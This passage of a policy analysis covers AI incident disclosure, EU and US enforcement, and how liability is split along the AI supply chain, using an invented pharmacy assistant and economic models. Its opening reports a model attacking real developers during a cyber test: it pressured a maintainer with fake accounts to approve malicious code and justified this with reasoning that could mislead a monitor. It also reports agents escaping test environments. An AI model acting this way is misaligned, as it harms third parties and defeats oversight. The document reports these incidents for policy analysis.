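Mythos 5 often justified its actions by reasoning, on poor evidence, that its targets were simulated. Anthropic had already concluded from its own incidents that such reasoning could mislead a monitor. Its monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, would probably not have flagged the behaviour, because the model's explanation made the attack look legitimate. A company that monitors an agent should therefore check what the agent did, using records the agent can't write, and not rely on its stated reasons. In AISI's case, network traffic led to the attack's discovery.

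### Who told whom in July

AISI notified GitHub, which hosts the software project, before publishing its report on 4 August. Together they removed what the agent had left behind and notified the users it had contacted. AISI and Anthropic later agreed that a few researchers at each organisation could study the full transcripts, while a larger group would see versions without sensitive details. AISI is also sharing the transcripts with METR for an independent review. This arrangement is a workable model for log access because it let the tester and the model's maker reach their own conclusions from the same evidence.

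iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI had also scanned about 40,000 transcripts from earlier tests, containing close to four million messages, for similar behaviour that nobody had noticed.

None of the AI incident rules appears to have required these disclosures. The EU's rules cover companies that sell models there, and AISI is a British government tester. SB 53 probably didn't require Anthropic to report either, because nobody was injured and the model deceived a software maintainer rather than its developer. Fake accounts pressed the maintainer to approve malicious code, but AISI found no resulting real-world harm. That makes the attempt on the software project a near miss, though the maintainer might reasonably consider it more serious.

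The gap matters because the incident was so informative. A rule covering serious near misses would have required a report even from a tester that did not want to make one.

### The EU's questions about escaped agents

Anthropic's four incidents differ from AISI's in how the model came to have internet access, which bears on who was responsible. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) says that AISI allowed access deliberately, whereas in Anthropic's cases a third party's test environment was misconfigured. The same evaluation partner had built all four environments. The model had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but it was on the open internet.

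As can happen in carmaking, the partner supplied a component that relied on an assumption, in this case that the environment was sealed, and someone had to check it. The partner could have tested the network settings, and Anthropic could have tried to reach an outside website before starting. An agreement between a provider and its tester should specify which company checks the connection, which company watches the traffic, and who may stop the test.

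OpenAI had disclosed a similar case in July, when its models breached Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. By October, the EU's AI Office was requesting information from both companies about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the office considered this insufficient.

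It is uncertain whether the AI Act covers models that escape from testing, a question raised in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Some lawyers argue that the Act's exemption for research excludes these incidents. The opposing argument is that a provider of a model with systemic risk must assess that risk, and that failing to do so can breach the Act even during internal research.

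The second reading fits the purpose of the rules better. A provider has to test dangerous abilities before it sells a model, so a law that didn't cover the tests would leave out the period when safeguards are most likely to be off. But the Commission can't ignore an exemption written into the Act, and it may need to base its case on the models the companies have already put on the market.

As of 6 December, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that it could do so in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. In the United States, California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face breach and other alleged attacks. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues,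 2026), the state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

### Monitoring the pharmacy assistant

The matrix for the invented pharmacy assistant needs further rows for the time after release. As before, one company does each task:

| Duty | Model provider | Fine-tuner | Application builder | Pharmacy chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
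| Look for misuse across the model's customers | Does | Supports | Supports | – |
| Review a sample of the assistant's answers | – | Informed | Does | Supports |
| Count the warnings that pharmacists ignore | – | – | Supports | Does |
| Keep a log of each check | – | – | Does | Approves |
| Report a suspected wrong answer | – | – | Informed | Does |
| Decide whether to switch a feature off | – | Informed | Does | Informed |
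| Find the cause | Supports | Supports | Does | Supports |
| Report a serious incident to the medical authority | – | Informed | Does | Supports |
| Contact affected patients | – | – | Supports | Does |
| Compare error reports and warn the model's other customers | Does | Supports | Supports | – |

The chain approves the logs because they contain its patients' data, and it should decide how long the builder keeps them. The builder leads the search for the cause of a failure because it has contracts with both the chain and the fine-tuner and can rerun the same request with one part of the system changed.

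Suppose that on Monday the provider moves the assistant to a new model version, which has passed the builder's tests. On Tuesday, a doctor prescribes the antibiotic trimethoprim to a patient who takes methotrexate for arthritis. The combination can severely suppress the bone marrow. The assistant reports no conflict, but the pharmacist knows the combination is dangerous and stops the prescription.

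She presses a button that sends the case to the builder with the log attached. The builder confirms that the software fetched the whole record, then runs the request on both model versions. The old version gives the warning, but the new one omits it when the record lists methotrexate under a brand name, which none of the builder's test cases did. The builder switches back to the old version that evening, which is possible only because the provider has kept it available.

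It then searches the logs for other patients with the same combination since Monday and finds three. The chain calls them. Two haven't started the antibiotic, and the third is already unwell and goes to hospital. If nobody had kept the logs, the chain would have had to search every prescription it dispensed in those two days, or wait for patients to fall ill.

The builder must now report to the medical device authority. Its time limit may have started with Tuesday's near miss, and could be 10 days instead of 15 because the patient is in hospital. But the law doesn't require the builder to tell the fine-tuner or the provider, even though other pharmacy products may be using the same model version.

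The contracts should fill that gap by adopting the staged deadlines of the Cyber Resilience Act. The chain would report a dangerous answer to the builder within 24 hours. Once the builder confirmed the error, it would have 24 hours to warn the fine-tuner and the provider, even if it didn't yet know the cause, and 72 hours to send them its test results. The provider would try to reproduce the error and, if it succeeded, warn every customer using that version within another day. A final report would follow the repair and include a new test case that lists methotrexate by its brand name.

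## Who pays for harm and how that changes spending on safety

In the hypothetical pharmacy example, a patient went to hospital because the assistant missed a dangerous combination of medicines. Someone has to pay for the treatment and the lost income. Who pays also matters to future patients, because a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to spend money on preventing it.

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm. Some liability depends on fault, so the injured person has to show that the company was careless. Under strict liability, the injured person only has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm. An indemnity between companies changes which company ultimately pays, but not whom the injured person can sue.

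A common proposal is to place the cost of harm on whoever can prevent it most cheaply, whom the legal scholar Guido Calabresi called the "cheapest cost avoider" in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). If pharmacy software fetches only half of a patient's record, the application builder should pay for the resulting harm, because it can fix the fault in its own code and the model provider can do almost nothing about it.

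The proposal is incomplete when both companies need to take care, because a rule that makes only one of them pay gives the other no reason to test. In the methotrexate case, the assistant missed the combination because the record listed the drug under a brand name. The provider could have tested brand names before releasing the new model version, and the builder could have included them in its own tests. Each company would probably have caught some errors that the other missed.

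### A worked example

Suppose an error would cause harm of 100, and each company can take care at a cost of 1.5.

| Who takes care | Probability of harm | Expected harm | Cost of care | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither company | 10% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| One company | 5% | 5 | 1.5 | 6.5 |
| Both companies | 1% | 1 | 3 | 4 |

If the builder pays for all the harm, it spends 1.5 to cut its expected loss from 10 to 5. The provider loses nothing when a patient is hurt, so it spends nothing. The total cost is 6.5, although 4 was possible.

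If the two companies split the cost of harm equally, both take care. When the builder is careful, the provider can spend 1.5 on care to cut its expected share of the harm from 2.5 to 0.5, a saving of 2. When the builder is careless, the same care saves the provider 2.5. The provider therefore gains by taking care in either case, and so does the builder. The total cost falls to 4.

The split doesn't have to be exactly equal. Once one company is careful, the other's care reduces the expected harm by 4, so spending 1.5 on care is worthwhile for any company that bears more than 37.5% of the harm.

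The result depends on care being cheap. If care cost each company 2.2, it would still be best for both to take it, but each would do so only if it bore more than 55% of the harm, and no split can give both more than half. A rule based on fault could lead both to take care, because a company that alone had been careless would pay for the whole harm, an expected 5, which is more than the cost of care. But a court would have to be able to tell which company had been careless.

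### Paying the provider to take care

A builder that has to pay for all the harm could pay the provider to test more. The extra testing would save the builder 4 and cost the provider 1.5, so any payment between those amounts would leave both better off. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if bargaining costs nothing, companies will reach the cheapest outcome no matter which of them the law makes pay for the harm.

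Bargaining works here only if the builder can see how much care the provider takes. A provider could take the money and skip the tests, and the builder probably wouldn't notice, because even without the tests nothing would go wrong 95% of the time. An indemnity partly avoids this problem. If the provider promised to cover half of any losses, the builder would only have to show that harm had occurred, and the provider would have the same reason to take care as if the law split liability equally.

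The companies must also be able to negotiate. A small builder usually has to accept the provider's standard terms, which may cap the provider's liability rather than extend it.

### A builder that can't pay

Now suppose the builder bears all the harm but can pay at most 20 before it goes bankrupt. Without care, it expects to pay 10% of 20, which is 2. Care would reduce this to 1 but costs 1.5, so the builder takes no care. It doesn't pay the provider to take care either. The total cost is 10, and injured patients bear 8 of it.

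Care would be worth its cost to the builder only if the builder could pay more than 30 in damages. Raising the damages would change nothing, because the builder already owes more than it can pay.

One remedy is to make the provider pay whatever the builder can't. The provider then faces a loss of 80 and takes care, which lowers the total to 6.5. It also has a reason to make the builder careful, since that would save the provider another 3.2 and leave the builder only 0.7 worse off. For example, the provider could offer a discount to builders that pass a set of tests. This is more realistic than a small builder paying a large provider to take care, because the provider writes the terms.

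Compulsory insurance is another remedy, provided the insurer checks what the builder does. To cover the missing 80, the insurer would have to charge about 8 for a careless builder and 4 for a careful one. If it charged everyone the same premium, patients would get their money but the builder would still have no reason to take care.

When the airbag maker Takata went bankrupt in 2017, carmakers had to pay for most of the remaining recalls of its airbags. Carmakers are usually larger than their suppliers, so the company responsible for the whole product can often afford to pay. In AI, the company that sells the finished product may be far smaller than the company that made the model, and less able to pay for harm.

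### A model with competing firms

Real companies also compete for customers and pass on costs in their prices. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, October 2026) presents a mathematical model that includes both. In it, one provider sells access to a foundation model to several similar firms. Tsoy's example is travel agencies with a chatbot that might give customers wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking.

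The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training and then negotiates a fee with each downstream firm. Each firm decides how much safety training to add, and the firms then compete. Only the firms bear the cost of accidents, through damaged reputations or penalties. The provider still has a reason to invest, because the firms will pay more for access to a safer model.

A firm's cost per unit of output is:

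c = a + b / (k + n<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>β</sup>

Here k is the number of training examples the firm adds, and n measures the provider's safety training. The cost a would remain even with perfect training, b measures how expensive the avoidable errors are, and β measures how quickly training reduces them. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the provider's general training carries over to the firm's own task. If ρ is 0.5, 10,000 of the provider's examples help the firm only as much as 100 of its own, but they also help the provider's other customers.

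Each firm in the model has a target level of safety and adds whatever the provider's training doesn't supply. If the target is 100 and the training supplies 30, the firm adds 70. If the training supplies 60, the firm adds 40.

Tsoy finds that competition generally makes downstream firms invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. Part of a firm's gain from a safer product is business taken from its rivals, which is no gain to the industry. The provider, by contrast, may invest too little because it receives only part of the value its safety work creates. Together, the firms would be willing to pay for more of this work, but each negotiates its own fee.

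In this model, minimum safety standards never reduce investment, whether they apply to the provider or to the downstream firms. But standards that are too strict reduce profits, and could lead firms to stop using the foundation model or the provider to leave the market.

### Why splitting liability changes nothing in Tsoy's model

Tsoy also considers what happens if a regulator moves part of the existing liability from the downstream firms to the provider. Safety investment stays the same. The provider raises its fees to cover its new costs, and every company ends up with the same profit as before.

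In the worked example, however, splitting the harm reduced the total cost from 6.5 to 4. The two results differ because Tsoy assumes that bargaining works. The firms know how much the provider has invested when they negotiate the fee, and in this version of the model they also negotiate how much safety training each firm will add.

The pharmacy assistant's builder is in a weaker position because it can't count the provider's training examples and probably pays the list price. So who bears the harm likely matters more in practice than in the model.

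Adding new liability is different from splitting existing liability. Tsoy finds that new liability increases investment if more training can prevent most of the accidents. If training can't prevent them, new liability mainly lowers profits, which can leave less money for safety.

The model assumes that regulators enforce their rules perfectly, and it leaves out catastrophes and firms that go bankrupt before paying for the harm they cause. Such firms would treat b as smaller than it is and choose a lower target.

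### When a safety rule makes a product less safe

Tsoy's result on minimum standards conflicts with an earlier one. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) proves that a weak standard that applies only to downstream firms can make the finished product less safe than no standard.

Laufer compares model providers to food suppliers in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* If the law required restaurants to inspect every ingredient but required nothing of their suppliers, the suppliers might relax their own checks. A model provider might likewise do less on safety once it knew the law would force its customers to make up for it.

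In the simplest version of the model, a provider brings a product to some level of safety, and a builder can then make it safer. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue in proportions they agree on in advance. Doing twice as much safety work costs four times as much.

Using the values in two of the paper's examples and assuming that the companies share revenue equally, the formulas give these results:

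| Rule | Provider adds | Builder adds | Final safety | Provider's profit | Builder's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Product must reach 0.49 before the builder sells it | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Provider must reach 0.5 and builder must reach 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without a rule, the builder adds 0.25 whatever the provider does, so if the provider did nothing, the product would reach only 0.25 and earn half as much. The rule forces the builder alone to bring the product up to 0.49, so the provider can stop spending and lose almost no revenue. The builder then does nearly twice as much work for almost no profit.

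Safety falls only slightly in this case, but it can fall further. With an equal split, any standard between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety, and one just above 0.375 lowers it by about a quarter. A standard above 0.5, the level the companies would have reached without a standard, can't lower safety in this way.

Laufer and colleagues also show how rules for both companies can help. Each company would benefit if both did more for safety, but neither can rely on the other to keep a promise to do so. The rules in the last row make that promise binding, which doubles safety and raises each company's profit by a third.

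### Why the two models disagree

The disagreement comes mainly from how downstream firms respond to a less safe foundation model. In Tsoy's model, these firms make up any shortfall in safety even if no rule requires it, so a weak rule changes nothing. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, downstream firms don't make up the shortfall until a rule forces them to, and the foundation model provider takes advantage of that.

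The timing of the negotiations also matters. In Tsoy's model, the provider negotiates its fee after investing, so cutting back on safety lowers the fee. In the other model, the provider agrees to its share of the revenue before investing.

Neither paper tests its assumptions against data on real companies. Small builders often can't tell that a model has become less safe, so they probably don't make up every shortfall, though Tsoy assumes they do. Many providers charge for each use rather than taking a fixed share of revenue, so the backfiring result applies less directly to them.

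Also, in both models, either company can supply safety. But a builder can't retrain a hosted model that has learned something false about a drug. If a rule required the builder to prevent errors that only the provider could fix, it might have to stop selling its product. The risk of losing that customer would give the provider a reason to fix the model, unless the builder was too small to matter to it.

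The safest choice under both models is to give duties to both companies. If lawmakers regulate only the builders, they should at least set the standard above what builders already achieve.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU is about to make it easier to claim against more than one company. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the revised Product Liability Directive, replaces rules from 1985 and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not at fault. Under the explanatory text reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, software developers, including providers of AI systems, count as manufacturers.

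A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. According to a European Parliament summary, the maker of a defective component is also liable if the component made the product defective and the product's manufacturer controlled its integration.

The builder of the pharmacy assistant would be its manufacturer, and the foundation model would probably count as a component, though no court has confirmed this yet. The provider could argue that a general-purpose model isn't defective just because it misses one combination of medicines, especially if its usage policy requires a qualified person to check medical answers.

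Several companies can be liable for the same harm, as the *EU product liability directive 101 chart* explains. If both the builder and the provider were liable, the injured patient could claim the full amount from either, and the company that paid could try to recover some of it from the other. If the builder went bankrupt, the provider would have to pay whatever the builder had not paid, as in one of the remedies in the worked example.

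The patient would still have to prove the claim, which is difficult when the evidence is inside two companies' software. The Directive lets courts order companies to disclose evidence in an understandable form. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, according to the law firm Reed Smith's client briefing *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

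Januschewsky (2026) notes in *Neue Produkthaftung* that manufacturers can also be liable for faulty updates, and for failing to supply security updates, as long as they control the software. A provider that hosts its model keeps that control. If it released a new version that no longer recognised methotrexate by its brand name, it couldn't escape liability merely because the original version had worked. The provider of an open-weight model has less control over the copies that other companies run.

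The Directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If the pharmacy assistant contained a free model from a university, the builder could be liable for the model's defects while the university was not.

ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that the new Directive will make a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand liable without fault for injuries to people, but not for money the agent loses. In ActuIA's example, JPMorgan leaves its customers to bear the losses from its AI agent. The Directive also covers some other losses, including lost data and medically recognised psychological injury.

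### What contracts can still change

The Directive doesn't let a company use a contract to escape liability to an injured person, but the companies can still agree among themselves who ends up paying. Reed Smith advises them to review their indemnities and to agree on who supplies safety updates and who must provide information for defending a claim.

The contract may undo some of the effect on safety spending. If the provider's terms make the builder cover all losses, and the builder can afford to, the provider ends up paying nothing and has less reason to take care. The patient still gets the money, but the companies are back to the result in the worked example where only the builder takes care.

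Under the Directive, a micro or small company that makes a software component can agree with the product's manufacturer to limit what the manufacturer may recover from it. This could help the pharmacy assistant's fine-tuner, if it is small enough. The rule doesn't help a small builder recover money from a large provider.

### Countries that aren't ready

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the Directive into national law. A correction to the text made clear that the Directive covers products that go on the market after 8 December. Products already on the market by then stay under the older rules.

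Reed Smith found that three countries, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania, had finished by late summer. Twelve more had draft laws, seven had taken only early steps, and five had shown no public progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Nicolas (2026) confirms in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that the German rules will apply to apps and AI systems from 9 December. Austria's government still hadn't put a bill before parliament by 4 December, Januschewsky reported.

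If a country is late to implement an EU directive, people there generally can't use the directive to sue another private party until national law implements it. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but a patient in Austria may still have a harder case than one in Germany.

National laws will also differ on harm that nobody could have foreseen. The Directive normally excuses a manufacturer if scientific and technical knowledge at the time couldn't have revealed the defect, but countries may opt out of this defence. Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany will keep it. This could matter for foundation models, since people sometimes discover a model's weaknesses long after its release.

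For harm outside the Directive, such as discrimination, people mostly have to rely on other national and EU laws. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament disagree about whether to revive such rules. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed one member, Brando Benifei, about the gaps the withdrawal left, including how to divide responsibility along the AI supply chain.

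### American claims against suppliers

The American case closest to this question is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, a service for talking to chatbot characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024. She also sued Google, arguing that it had helped create the service's language model.

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando allowed most of the case to continue. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also allowed the claim that Google was liable as a component maker. Under Florida law, a component maker can be liable if the component is defective or if the maker took a substantial part in building it into the final product.

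The court ruled only that Garcia's allegations would be enough to hold Google liable if she could prove them. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury considered the evidence.

Google was also much closer to Character.AI than a provider usually is to its customers. Character.AI's founders had worked on language models at Google, and in 2024 Google hired them back and licensed the company's technology. A provider that sells the same model to thousands of builders takes little part in designing their products, so someone suing it would probably have to show that the model itself was defective.

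Suppliers can also face claims that they acted as their customers' agents. Blycha and colleagues cite *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a California federal court in 2024 allowed such a claim against a seller of AI software for screening job applicants. The argument suits a supplier that does part of its customer's job, but it would be harder to use against the maker of a general-purpose model inside the screening software.

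The same paper cites a Canadian case in which Air Canada argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal rejected that argument. The customer didn't have to find out who had made the chatbot, because the airline had put it on its website.

### California's case against OpenAI

California's lawsuit of 16 November 2026 against OpenAI shows how a state can act against a model provider without a product liability claim. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state alleges unfair business practices and a public nuisance, meaning interference with rights that a community shares. According to the complaint, about 700 AI agents attacked Hugging Face over two and a half days. The state also says that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed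 only 27 publicly.

OpenAI also allegedly withheld details from investigators (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the technical reports and stronger safeguards it had produced since the attack (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

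The case concerns OpenAI's own tests, so it won't decide whether a provider is liable for an application that a customer builds. The claim about misleading safety statements may still matter to builders, because they rely on such statements when they choose a model.

The state wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be $400,000. The court could count violations differently, such as by the number of people misled. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and to change how it works. Those orders would probably affect its safety spending more than the penalties.

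The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI announced bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026) notes that the company had faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users. Character.AI trained its own models at first and later planned to use more models from other companies, so it was partly a model provider and partly an application builder.

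Character.AI's user data was one of the assets a buyer might pay for. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) describes the states' objection to selling people's conversations. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) reports that a buyer won the auction for the platform in early December with a bid of just over $32 million, subject to court approval. The service will continue, and the buyer will receive most user data, but not the accounts or data of users under 18.

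Buyers in this kind of sale usually take over the business free of most earlier claims. People with unpaid claims against the old company then have to share the proceeds with its other creditors. An injured user could win a lawsuit against the old company and still receive only part of the award.

Character.AI was once worth over $1 billion, but its value later fell dramatically. Its decline shows that a regulator can't judge from a company's size at launch whether it will be able to pay for harm years later. It doesn't show that Character.AI neglected safety because it expected to go bankrupt, since the company had a great deal to lose and the lawsuits may not have caused its failure.

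If a builder bought insurance while it still had money, the policy could protect its users after the builder failed. A claim against the model's supplier could also help, as Garcia's claim against Google might have done. For the pharmacy assistant, the chain could ask the builder for proof of insurance before signing the contract, and the insurer could make cover depend on the builder running the tests it had agreed to.
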